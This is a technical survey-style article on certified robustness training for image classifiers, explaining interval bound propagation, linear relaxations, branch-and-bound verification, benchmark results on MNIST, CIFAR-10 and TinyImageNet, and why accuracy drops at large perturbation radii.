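# Certified robustness training at large perturbation radii

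## What certified training does and how its results are scored

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that one can later prove, for a given input, that no change below a chosen size will make the network misclassify it. It is a defense against adversarial examples, which researchers first described around 2013. These are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person would still give them the same label, but the network mislabels them, often with high confidence.

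The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has already altered. It works well against the attacks people have tried. But De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that a network that withstands every known attack may still fall to a stronger, untried one. Formal verification rules this out by proving that no successful attack exists, but for most networks the proof takes far too long to find. Certified training produces networks for which the proof is feasible, but these networks are less accurate on ordinary images. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how large a change the proof has to cover.

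### The threat model

A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. Almost all work on deterministic certified training uses the same one. The attacker may change every input value independently, each by at most ε, the perturbation radius. For an image $x$ the allowed set is

$$\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

where $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any single value. Mathematicians call this set an ℓ∞ ball, although its shape is a cube with sides of length 2ε.

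Digital images normally store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which programs rescale to the range 0 to 1. A radius of 2/255 therefore lets the attacker change each pixel's red, green and blue values by up to two levels in either direction. A radius of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight levels, or about 3% of the full range. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the cube of allowed images around it has $2^{3072}$ corners, far too many to check one at a time.

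On MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits, the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3. A radius of 0.3 lets the attacker shift a pixel by up to 76 levels, compared with 8 levels at a radius of 8/255. But most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white. At 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so the stroke stays brighter than its background. Radii are therefore not comparable across datasets, and "large" means large for the dataset in question.

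The main alternative threat model is the ℓ2 ball, which limits the Euclidean size of the change. Randomised smoothing, whose guarantees hold with high probability but not certainty, is most effective for this threat model.

### One objective, bounded from two sides

Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's scores, one per class, also known as logits; θ stands for the weights. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of error in classification, the ideal of robust training is

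$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the loss on the allowed image where the network does worst. Training adjusts the weights to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over images $x$ with correct labels $y$. Madry and colleagues put the problem in this form in 2018.

The inner maximum is hard to compute. The networks consist of linear layers with ReLUs between them, which apply the function $\max(0,t)$ to each neuron's input. Finding the exact worst case for such networks is an NP-complete problem, and training would have to solve it for every image at every step. Practical methods therefore approximate the maximum from below or from above.

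An attack approximates it from below. The simplest, FGSM, takes one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest under the ℓ∞ limit:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point of the cube and takes several smaller steps of the same kind, returning to the nearest point of the cube whenever a step leaves it. The image it ends on is in the cube, so its loss is a lower bound on the maximum loss over the cube. Adversarial training minimises this lower bound. A low value doesn't prove that the maximum is low, since the attack may have missed an image with a higher loss.

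A convex relaxation approximates the maximum from above. It replaces the set of outputs the network can actually produce by a larger set of simpler shape, and takes the worst case over that. Every real output lies inside the larger set, so the result cannot be too low. Together the two give

$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}(x, y).$$

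Certified training in its original form minimises the right-hand side. A low value guarantees robustness, but a high value may mean either that the network is vulnerable or that the enclosing set is too big. An optimiser can likewise lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$ either by making the network more robust or by changing it so that the relaxation is more accurate. Much of the dispute over large radii is about how far the second effect has replaced the first.

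### From score differences to a loss

The step from bounds on the network to a bound on the loss goes through the differences between scores. For the correct class $y$ and a rival class $i$, let

$$z_i(x') = f_\theta(x')_y - f_\theta(x')_i .$$

The network classifies $x'$ correctly when every $z_i(x')$ is positive, and it is robust at $x$ when every $z_i$ stays positive over the whole cube. A verifier is a program that computes a lower bound $\underline{z}_i$ on each $z_i$ over the cube. If all these bounds are positive, the network is proven robust at $x$.

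Cross-entropy depends on the scores only through these differences, and it rises as any of them falls. Putting in the lower bounds therefore gives an upper bound on the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}(x,y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline{z}_i}\Big).$$

With three classes, if the bounds for the two rivals are 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.41 and the image is certified. If the second bound drops to −1, the loss rises to about 1.35 and the image is no longer certified. Whenever the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, all the bounds are positive. Even with exact minima, the formula is slightly pessimistic, at least with more than two classes, because the worst image for one rival may not be the worst for another.

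### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to get the bounds is interval bound propagation (IBP), which gives each neuron one lower and one upper number and carries these through the network layer by layer. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between $l$ and $u$. Let $c = (u+l)/2$ be the centre of that box and $r = (u-l)/2$ its half-width. For an affine layer, which computes $Wx + b$, the output box has

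$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

with $|W|$ the matrix of absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, which never decreases as its input grows, it is enough to apply the function to both ends:

$$l' = \max(0, l), \qquad u' = \max(0, u).$$

The calculation starts from $c = x$ and $r = \epsilon$ in every coordinate. The last affine layer includes the subtraction of scores, so its lower bounds are the $\underline{z}_i$. Each affine layer takes two matrix products where an ordinary pass takes one, so IBP is fast enough to run at every training step.

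Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate the method on the toy network $y = 2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU turns this into [0, 2], and the output lies in [0, 2]. Here the interval is exact. It stops being exact when two neurons depend on the same inputs, because IBP treats them as if they could vary separately. Let $s = x_1 + x_2$ and let the score difference be

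$$z = 0.4 + \text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(s - 1).$$

The true range of $z$ is [0.4, 1.4], so the network is robust. IBP bounds the first ReLU to [0, 2] and the second to [0, 1], then combines the lowest value of one with the highest of the other. This gives a range of [−0.6, 2.4] for $z$, which is too loose to prove that the network is robust.

The error in interval bounds accumulates with depth and grows with the radius, and the bounds can be quite weak for networks in general. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed that training with a suitable loss and schedule adapts the network so that the bounds become tight. Their networks had higher verified accuracy on three image datasets than networks trained with more sophisticated methods.

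### Tighter relaxations and branch and bound

Other relaxations keep some of the dependence that IBP discards. CROWN and DeepPoly enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and substitute these backwards through the layers to get a lower bound on the score difference that is linear in the input. The minimum of this bound over the input cube is easy to compute. In the example, the best choice of lines raises the lower bound from −0.6 to −0.1, which is still negative and so does not prove robustness. CROWN-IBP saves time by using plain intervals for all the inner neurons and the linear method only for the final output. Wong and Kolter's convex outer adversarial polytope encloses the graph of each ReLU in the smallest triangle that fits. This turns the bounding problem into a linear programme, whose solution the method bounds using the dual.

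All of these verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they can fail to certify a robust network. Given enough time, a complete verifier can always determine whether the network is robust. Most use branch and bound, which picks an unstable neuron, a ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive within the cube, and treats the two cases separately. In each case the ReLU is linear, so the bounds on everything after it tighten. The verifier keeps splitting unresolved cases until it has bounded every case above zero, found a real counterexample, or run out of time.

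The example needs only one split, on the sign of $s$. If $s \le 0$, both ReLUs output zero and $z = 0.4$. If $s \ge 0$, the first ReLU outputs $s$ and a straight line bounds the second from above by $s/2$, so $z \ge 0.4 + s/2 \ge 0.4$. In a real network, each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so verification takes exponential time in the worst case.

Researchers now use the two kinds of bound at different stages. They train with bounds that are fast to compute, nearly always IBP, and verify the trained network with branch and bound. Many recent methods also train on a hybrid loss that mixes the attack's lower bound with the interval bound. This loss may not be an upper bound on the worst case, so it cannot certify robustness by itself. That does not weaken the guarantee, which comes from running the verifier after training.

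### Three accuracies and what lies between them

Researchers score a network on three measures, each a percentage of a test set. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network's classification is correct throughout the cube. Adversarial accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks, most commonly AutoAttack, an ensemble that users don't need to tune.

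The goal is to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly everywhere in the cube, whether or not anyone can prove it. None of these measures gives it directly, but together they bound it from below and above.

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust} \;\le\; \text{adversarial} \;\le\; \text{natural}$$

The first inequality holds because a sound verifier never certifies a vulnerable image, though it may fail to certify a robust one. The second holds because a successful attack produces an actual misclassified image, though attacks may miss some vulnerable images. The last holds because the cube includes the unperturbed image.

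The gap between certified and adversarial accuracy varies widely. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, the network with the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 64.41% and an adversarial accuracy of 67.69%, a gap of about three points. A network of the same architecture trained with PGD has an adversarial accuracy of 72.41% and a certified accuracy of roughly zero. The evidence for that zero is thin because the verifier ran on only ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a more thorough check of comparable networks, on 500 images with up to 600 seconds each. It certified 1.2% of the images at 2/255 and none at 8/255, while accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.26% and 41.62% respectively. The true robust accuracy of the 2/255 network could therefore be anywhere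 between 1.2% and 73.26%. PGD-trained networks have held up well against strong attacks, which suggests that it is towards the top of that range, but nobody has proved this.

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) collects results from earlier publications, including those for a 2024 network. With the same weights, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 51.35% under incomplete verification and 63.24% under branch and bound. Comparisons between papers that used different verifiers or time limits are therefore hard to trust.

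### The benchmarks and the gap between radii

Most papers report results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, each of which has 10,000 test images. MNIST has ten classes of digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 has ten classes of objects and animals in colour at 32 by 32, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64. The usual radius for TinyImageNet is 1/255. The standard network, CNN7, has seven convolutional and linear layers, with a ReLU after every layer except the last. It has more than ten million parameters, which is small by current standards but large for a verifier to handle.

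Mao and colleagues built the CTBench benchmark because earlier papers tended to quote one another's numbers despite differences in verifier, time limit and tuning. They reimplemented the main methods in one library, tuned each systematically and verified all the networks in the same way. For each task, the table lists the network with the highest certified accuracy, beside the natural accuracy of a CNN7 that had only ordinary training.

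| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary training: natural (%) | Best certified network: natural (%) | Adversarial (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.16 | 98.58 | 98.52 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50 | 98.56 | 94.66 | 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96 | 35.97 | 28.49 | 27.73 |

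These numbers probably overstate performance somewhat. Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, but called the practice problematic. When they instead tuned on a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, the results were almost always worse, though having fewer images to train on may account for part of that. Results also varied when the same configuration was retrained from different random seeds, with a standard deviation of up to half a point.

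In the two CIFAR-10 rows, certified accuracy falls from 64.41% at a radius of 2/255 to 35.41% at 8/255. A network that predicts the same class for every image would have a certified accuracy of 10%, since it would be correct on a tenth of the images and no perturbation could change its output.

Later work has hardly improved results at the large radius. Plain IBP, the 2018 method with some later improvements to initialisation and regularisation, reaches 55.99% at the small radius and 35.28% at the large one in the same benchmark. Later methods in that benchmark have added more than eight points at the small radius and about a tenth of a point at the large one. In the independent retuning by Kaulen and colleagues, the best results were 64.54% and 35.35%, and they describe progress at larger radii as stalled. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del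 Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 65.08% and 35.84%, the highest of these figures for ReLU networks. SortNet, an architecture without ReLUs, reaches 40.39% at the large radius.

Some decline is expected between 2/255 and 8/255, since the attacker can change each coordinate by four times as much. The best adversarially trained network in CTBench falls from 72.42% to 42.48% in adversarial accuracy, a drop about as large as the one in certified accuracy. On unperturbed images, however, the best certified network loses almost twenty-five points and misclassifies nearly half of the images at 8/255, while the adversarially trained network loses only about ten points, from 89.18% to 78.95%.

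## How interval bounds widen as the radius grows

Interval arithmetic may partly explain why certified training loses so much natural accuracy at large radii. IBP requires a positive lower bound, which equals the interval's centre minus its half-width, and the half-width changes at every layer.

### The width recursion

Since an affine layer turns the vector of half-widths $r$ into $|W|r$, each neuron adds up the half-widths of its inputs, weighted by the absolute values of the connecting weights. Biases move an interval but don't widen it. The effect of a ReLU depends on where the interval lies relative to zero. For an interval with centre $c$ and half-width $r$, the half-width after the ReLU is

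$$r' = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } c \ge r \quad \text{(active)} \\ 0 & \text{if } c \le -r \quad \text{(inactive)} \\ (c+r)/2 & \text{otherwise} \quad \text{(unstable).} \end{cases}$$

An active neuron keeps its whole width and an inactive one removes it. An unstable neuron keeps only the part of the interval above zero, which is a share $(1 + c/r)/2$ of the width. Let $D_k$ be the diagonal matrix of these shares in layer $k$, with 1 for each active neuron and 0 for each inactive one. For a network with $K$ affine layers, the output half-width is

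$$r_K = \epsilon\, |W_K|\, D_{K-1}\, |W_{K-1}| \cdots D_1\, |W_1|\, \mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones.

As long as no neuron is unstable, the matrices $D_k$ do not change with ε, so the width of the output interval is proportional to the radius, and its centre is the score difference $z(x)$ on the unperturbed image. If $A$ is the factor that multiplies ε, IBP certifies the image for every radius below $z(x)/A$. Going from 2/255 to 8/255 makes the interval four times as wide, so the network needs either four times the score difference or a quarter of the amplification $A$. Once neurons become unstable, the width is no longer proportional to the radius, because a neuron that was inactive at a small radius and contributed no width starts to contribute when its interval crosses zero.

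### A network with two hidden neurons

A small example shows how much of the width can be spurious. Take the input $x = (0.5, 0.2)$, two hidden neurons with inputs $a_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $a_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the score difference

$$z = \text{ReLU}(a_1) - \text{ReLU}(a_2) + 0.1.$$

On the unperturbed input, $a_1 = 0.7$, $a_2 = 0.3$ and $z = 0.5$.

While both neurons are active, $z = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) + 0.1 = 2x_2 + 0.1$. Since $x_1$ cancels, an attacker minimizes $z$ by lowering $x_2$ by ε, which gives a true minimum of $0.5 - 2\epsilon$. Above a radius of 0.15, $a_2$ can turn negative, but only if $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$, and $z$ is then well above its minimum. The formula holds up to a radius of 0.25, where the minimum reaches zero.

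IBP gives each of $a_1$ and $a_2$ a half-width of $2\epsilon$. It combines the lowest value of $a_1$, $0.7 - 2\epsilon$, with the highest value of $a_2$, $0.3 + 2\epsilon$, to get a lower bound of $0.5 - 4\epsilon$.

| Radius | True minimum of z | IBP lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |

The network is robust at every radius below 0.25, but IBP certifies it only below 0.125. An attacker could reach the IBP bound only by lowering $x_1$ for the first neuron while raising it for the second, which is impossible. The resulting error is 2ε, which is small enough for IBP to certify the network at a radius of 0.05 but too large at 0.2.

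While both neurons are active, the true range depends on $|W_2 W_1|$, but IBP uses $|W_2||W_1|$. Here $W_2 W_1 = (0, 2)$ and $|W_2||W_1| = (2, 2)$. Each entry of $W_2 W_1$ adds up the signed contributions of all paths from one input to the output, so paths with opposite signs cancel. IBP adds up their absolute values, so it is exact across layers of active neurons only when no paths cancel. A linear relaxation such as CROWN keeps the signs, so its bounds are exact on this network until $a_2$ becomes unstable.

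IBP includes the subtraction of class scores in the last affine layer so that weights shared by two classes can cancel. In an ablation, Gowal and colleagues found that this gave a small but consistent improvement, especially for networks of limited capacity.

### Growth with depth

The errors of successive layers multiply. The wrapping effect is a standard illustration of this from interval arithmetic, and Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019) applied it to neural networks in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Suppose a layer rotates a square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original, and the next layer starts from that box. After eight such rotations, the true square is back where it began, but the interval box is 16 times as wide.

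Trained networks don't consist of rotations, but untrained ones behave even worse. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated the expected growth for random weights. If a neuron has $n$ inputs of equal width, the affine layer multiplies that width by $n\,\mathbb{E}|W|$ on average. The ReLU then halves it. With weights symmetric about zero, a centre at $c$ is as likely as one at $-c$, and two neurons with those centres keep exactly one full width between them, at any radius. The expected growth per layer, which Shi and colleagues call the difference gain, is therefore

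$$\frac{n}{2}\, \mathbb{E}|W|.$$

Common initialisation methods make this number large because they are designed to keep the size of ordinary signals steady from layer to layer. An ordinary signal is a sum of $n$ terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so the sum grows like √n and weights of size around 1/√n keep it steady. Interval widths are never negative and cannot cancel, so their sum grows like $n$, and the same weights multiply the width by a factor of order √n. For the default Xavier initialisation in PyTorch, the gain is √n/4. In CNN7, this is 1.30 in the first convolution, 6.00 or 8.48 in each of the other four, and 45.25 in the hidden fully connected layer, which has 32,768 inputs.

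Multiplying the gains of all six hidden layers gives a factor of about 150,000. On images scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 becomes a half-width of almost 5,000 before the classification layer, and a radius of 2/255 becomes about 1,200. Both are too wide to be useful. The random network amplifies every radius by the same factor, so the bounds explode at initialisation even for small radii.

### What exploded bounds do to training

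If the lower bounds on all nine score differences of a CIFAR-10 image are around −1,000, the verified loss is about 1,000. Shrinking one layer's weights by 1% narrows the output interval by 1% and lowers the loss by about 10. Learning something about the image that raises the correct class's score by 1 lowers the loss by only 1. The gradient therefore mostly shrinks weights and switches neurons off. A network with every neuron off and equal scores for all classes has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. This is far below 1,000, but the network is useless and receives little gradient to recover because its neurons are off.

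Gowal and colleagues avoided this with a schedule. Training starts at ε = 0, where the interval is a single point and the verified loss equals the ordinary one, and ε then rises slowly to its target. They also mixed the two losses,

$$\kappa\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y) + (1-\kappa)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}(x, y),$$

and lowered κ from 1 to 1/2 during training. They reported that the gradual increase of ε was necessary, and their ablation supported this. Each small increase widens the intervals only a little, and training can narrow them again before the next. Shi and colleagues describe the long schedule as, in effect, a costly way to find a good initialisation for training at the full radius.

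Researchers now usually distinguish a warm-up phase, which is ordinary training before any bounds enter the loss, from a ramp-up phase, during which ε rises. Together, the two phases became very long. In 2020, Xu and colleagues trained a CROWN-IBP network on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training set), and warm-up and ramp-up took up 900 of them.

Morawiecki and colleagues found that plain IBP failed to converge on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 when they raised ε 2.5 times as fast as in the original schedule. The interval widths in the hidden layers never settled. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255, IBP had trouble even with the original schedule. Error on ordinary images quickly fell to about 20%, but verified error was 100% for more than 100 epochs, meaning that none of the network's correct classifications could be verified.

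To fix this, they added the squared interval widths of all layers to the loss, which gives each hidden layer a direct gradient towards narrower intervals. Training then progressed steadily in both cases. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, verified error after 100 epochs was more than 20 points lower than with plain IBP. But the two methods had comparable error rates overall by the end of the full schedule, so the penalty mainly made training faster and more stable.

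Some theoretical evidence suggests that large radii make training harder. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) includes a proof step that requires ε to stay below an explicit bound. This evidence is weak, because training may still succeed when ε exceeds that bound.

### The devices of Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues aimed to remove the need for long schedules, starting with the initialisation. They draw weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which makes the difference gain exactly 1 for any layer size. In CNN7's large fully connected layer, these weights are about 40 times smaller than the default ones. With this initialisation, however, ordinary signals shrink as they pass through the network, which may hamper early training, when ε is still close to zero.

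Shi and colleagues also addressed the balance between active and inactive neurons. An inactive neuron's interval has zero width after the ReLU, so IBP training tends to switch neurons off, and they found more inactive neurons when the ramp-up was shorter. They recommended batch normalisation after every hidden layer, including the fully connected one, where earlier networks had left it out. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron's input to a standard mean and variance, here calculated from unperturbed images. The shift moves intervals back towards zero, so fewer are entirely negative. When Shi and colleagues removed batch normalisation from their full method at 8/255, the share of inactive neurons rose from 76% to 91% and certified accuracy fell from 34.42% to 30.09%.

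Batch normalisation partly offsets the new initialisation, because dividing small signals by their small standard deviation widens the intervals again. Some of the benefit remains, since in the first epoch the logarithm of the ratio of last-layer width to input width was 11.56 with the new initialisation and 16.29 without it.

The last device is a regulariser with two terms, active only while ε is rising. One term limits the widths:

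$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tightness}} = \frac{1}{\tau m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{ReLU}\!\left(\tau - \frac{\bar\Delta_0}{\bar\Delta_i}\right).$$

Here $\bar\Delta_i$ is the average width in layer $i$, $\bar\Delta_0$ the width of the input, and $m$ the number of hidden layers. With τ = 0.5, as in their experiments, a layer incurs a penalty only if its intervals are on average more than twice as wide as the input's. The other term computes the ratio between the active and inactive neurons' contributions to the mean of each layer's interval centres, and the same ratio for the variance. It penalises the layer if either ratio is outside the range from τ to 1/τ. Both terms are weighted by $\lambda_0(1 - \epsilon/\epsilon_{\text{target}})$, which reaches zero at the full radius, so from then on training minimises only the verified loss.

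The table gives their ablation results for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with error rates converted to accuracies. Each number is the mean of five runs. The shorter schedule uses 20 of its 70 epochs for ramp-up, and the longer one uses 80 of 160. The verifier is plain IBP.

| Components | Certified, 70 epochs (%) | Certified, 160 epochs (%) | Natural, 160 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 29.82 | 30.57 | 42.92 |
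| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 28.88 | 30.79 | 42.79 |
| Batch normalisation after every hidden layer ("full") | 30.12 | 32.99 | 46.20 |
| Full, with initialisation | 30.40 | 32.37 | 45.41 |
| Full, with initialisation and tightness term | 31.04 | 33.26 | 46.92 |
| Full, with initialisation and balance term | 30.62 | 33.54 | 46.71 |
| Full, with both terms but default initialisation | 30.71 | 33.66 | 47.55 |
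| All devices | 31.19 | 34.42 | 48.28 |

On the longer schedule, adding batch normalisation to one fully connected layer gave the biggest single gain, over two points. The initialisation alone did not help and may have hurt slightly, but it was useful when combined with the regulariser. All the techniques together gained 1.4 points over full batch normalisation. Even with all of them in place, moving from the shorter to the longer schedule gained more than three points, so a gradual ramp-up was still needed.

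The best run still used only about a twentieth of the computation of the 2,000-epoch network of Xu and colleagues, and it reached 34.97% after 160 epochs, compared with 33.38% for that network. CROWN-IBP has tighter bounds and already leaves more neurons active. With it, batch normalisation helped but the initialisation and regulariser made no significant difference, which fits the diagnosis that these two correct a weakness of plain intervals.

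These devices improved on plain IBP with full batch normalisation by 1.6 points at 2/255, 1.4 at 8/255 and 0.8 at 16/255, although the figures for 2/255 and 16/255 come from single runs. If exploding bounds at the start of training were the main obstacle at large radii, the gains should have been largest there. IBP with careful later tuning still certifies only about 35% of images at 8/255. Poor initialisation made large-radius training slow and fragile, but it probably explains little of the remaining gap in accuracy.

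### What current methods keep

Nearly all of these techniques are still in use. According to Kaulen and colleagues, recent methods start from the initialisation of Shi and colleagues, put batch normalisation before every ReLU and apply the two-part regulariser during ramp-up. They also increase ε exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that, with a smooth transition. Early work increased it linearly throughout. The newer schedule keeps ε small for longer at the start, when the network is least stable.

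The gradual shift from ordinary to verified loss had fallen out of use. Shi and colleagues and the CTBench benchmark both used only the verified loss for IBP. Kaulen and colleagues added κ, the weight on the ordinary loss, back to the settings in their automated search and found it highly important for IBP at every radius they tested. The best trade-offs often gave the ordinary loss more weight than in earlier work and used longer warm-up and ramp-up. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the shift should have been kept for CROWN-IBP too.

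Their search allowed up to five epochs of warm-up, whereas earlier studies had used at most one. Ramp-up could last from ten epochs to three quarters of training. The preferred lengths varied by method and dataset. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, more warm-up improved MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted sum of an attack's loss and the interval loss. SABR, which propagates a smaller box placed around an attack's result, did better with a longer ramp-up on CIFAR-10 but a shorter one on TinyImageNet.

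In the sample configurations with the highest certified accuracy for each of four methods, ε rose for 74 to 108 of the 160 epochs at 2/255, and for 111 to 163 of the 260 epochs at 8/255. The ramp-up was longer at the larger radius but took a similar share of training, roughly half. Kaulen and colleagues fixed the longer total in advance, so this doesn't show that the larger radius needs more epochs.

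The schedule may also end at a radius larger than the test radius. Gowal and colleagues noticed that a larger training radius can generalise better, but Shi and colleagues saw little benefit on CIFAR-10 from making it 10% larger. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, the training radius strongly influenced IBP at 8/255, and larger values gave higher certified accuracy. The IBP configuration with the highest certified accuracy trained at 1.47 times the test radius, or almost 12/255. But the search also varied the learning rate, the optimiser and the loss weights, so its results do not isolate the effect of the schedule.

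## Unstable neurons and the cost of a proof

An image that interval bounds fail to certify may still be provably robust. Linear relaxations and branch and bound can often complete the proof, but the computation they need depends partly on the number of unstable neurons, which increases with the radius.

### Active, inactive and unstable

Let $l$ and $u$ be lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input over the cube of allowed images. The neuron is active if $l \ge 0$, inactive if $u \le 0$ and unstable if $l < 0 < u$.

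Active and inactive neurons are both stable, meaning that each computes a linear function over the whole cube. If every neuron is stable, the score difference is an affine function of the image, $z(x') = w \cdot x' + b$, and its exact minimum over the cube is

$$z(x) - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

No search is necessary in that case. All the difficulty of an exact proof comes from unstable neurons.

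Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends on the bounds as well as the network. Loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable, but not the reverse. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU is truly stable is NP-hard, so published counts of unstable neurons are estimates. The problem is hard because a ReLU added after the score difference $z$ would be active over the whole cube exactly when $z$ never becomes negative, which is what the verifier has to prove.

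For a fixed network, a larger radius can only add unstable neurons, since the larger cube contains the smaller one.

### The error at one neuron

The graph of an unstable ReLU bends at zero. The tightest convex shape around it is a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Its two lower edges lie on the graph itself, and its upper edge gives the bound

$$\text{ReLU}(v) \le \frac{u\,(v - l)}{u - l}.$$

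This bound is least accurate at the bend. There the ReLU outputs zero, but the line has a height of

$$\frac{-lu}{u-l}.$$

The triangle has base $-l$ and height $u$, so its area is $-lu/2$. In terms of the interval's centre $c$ and half-width $r$, the largest error is $(r^2 - c^2)/(2r)$ and the area is $(r^2 - c^2)/2$. For a neuron centred at zero, the largest error is $r/2$ and the area is $r^2/2$. Both grow with $r$, so a larger radius makes each unstable neuron's relaxation looser.

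The two effects multiply. If all the neurons in a layer have half-width $r$ and their centres are spread evenly around zero, the number of unstable neurons is proportional to $r$ and their average largest error is $r/3$, so the total error is proportional to $r^2$. In the first hidden layer of a fixed network, $r$ is proportional to ε, so going from 2/255 to 8/255 would multiply that layer's total error by 16. The factor should be larger in deeper layers, because their input bounds already contain the errors of earlier layers. This calculation assumes the same network at both radii, whereas certified training produces a different network for each radius.

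### The two-neuron network again

The earlier example had the input $x = (0.5, 0.2)$, hidden inputs $a_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $a_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the score difference $z = \text{ReLU}(a_1) - \text{ReLU}(a_2) + 0.1$. At a radius of 0.2, $a_1$ lies in [0.3, 1.1] and is active, but $a_2$ lies in [−0.1, 0.7] and is unstable. The upper edge of its triangle is $0.875\,a_2 + 0.0875$. Since $z$ subtracts this neuron's output, an upper bound on the neuron gives a lower bound on $z$:

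$$z \ge a_1 - 0.875\,a_2 + 0.0125 = 0.125\,x_1 + 1.875\,x_2 + 0.0125 .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0$, where it equals 0.05. Since this is positive, the network is robust at this radius. The interval bound, −0.3, was too low to prove this.

At a radius of 0.24, $a_2$ lies in [−0.18, 0.78] and the upper edge is $0.8125\,a_2 + 0.14625$. The same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.07, so the linear relaxation fails to prove robustness, although the true minimum is 0.02.

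Splitting on the sign of $a_2$ gives a proof. If $a_2 \ge 0$, the neuron outputs $a_2$ and $z = 2x_2 + 0.1$, which is at least 0.02. If $a_2 \le 0$, the neuron outputs zero and $z = a_1 + 0.1$, which is at least 0.32. Both lower bounds are positive, so the network is robust at 0.24 too.

The neuron $a_2$ becomes unstable at a radius of 0.15. From there to 0.25, the linear bound is $0.65 - 3\epsilon$ and the true minimum is $0.5 - 2\epsilon$. The linear relaxation therefore certifies the network up to a radius of about 0.217, while branch and bound certifies it up to the true limit of 0.25. Interval bounds certify it only up to 0.125, before any neuron is unstable. Unstable neurons therefore can't fully explain why interval bounds are loose, since intervals also ignore cancellation between active neurons.

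### Why the number of cases can double with each neuron

Exact verifiers can express the choice between the two cases as a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, uses a standard encoding of this kind. For a neuron with input $v$ and output $y$, it requires

$$y \ge v, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le v - l(1-a), \quad y \le u\,a .$$

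Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = v$, and $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$. If $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle above. A stable neuron doesn't need this variable because its case is already known.

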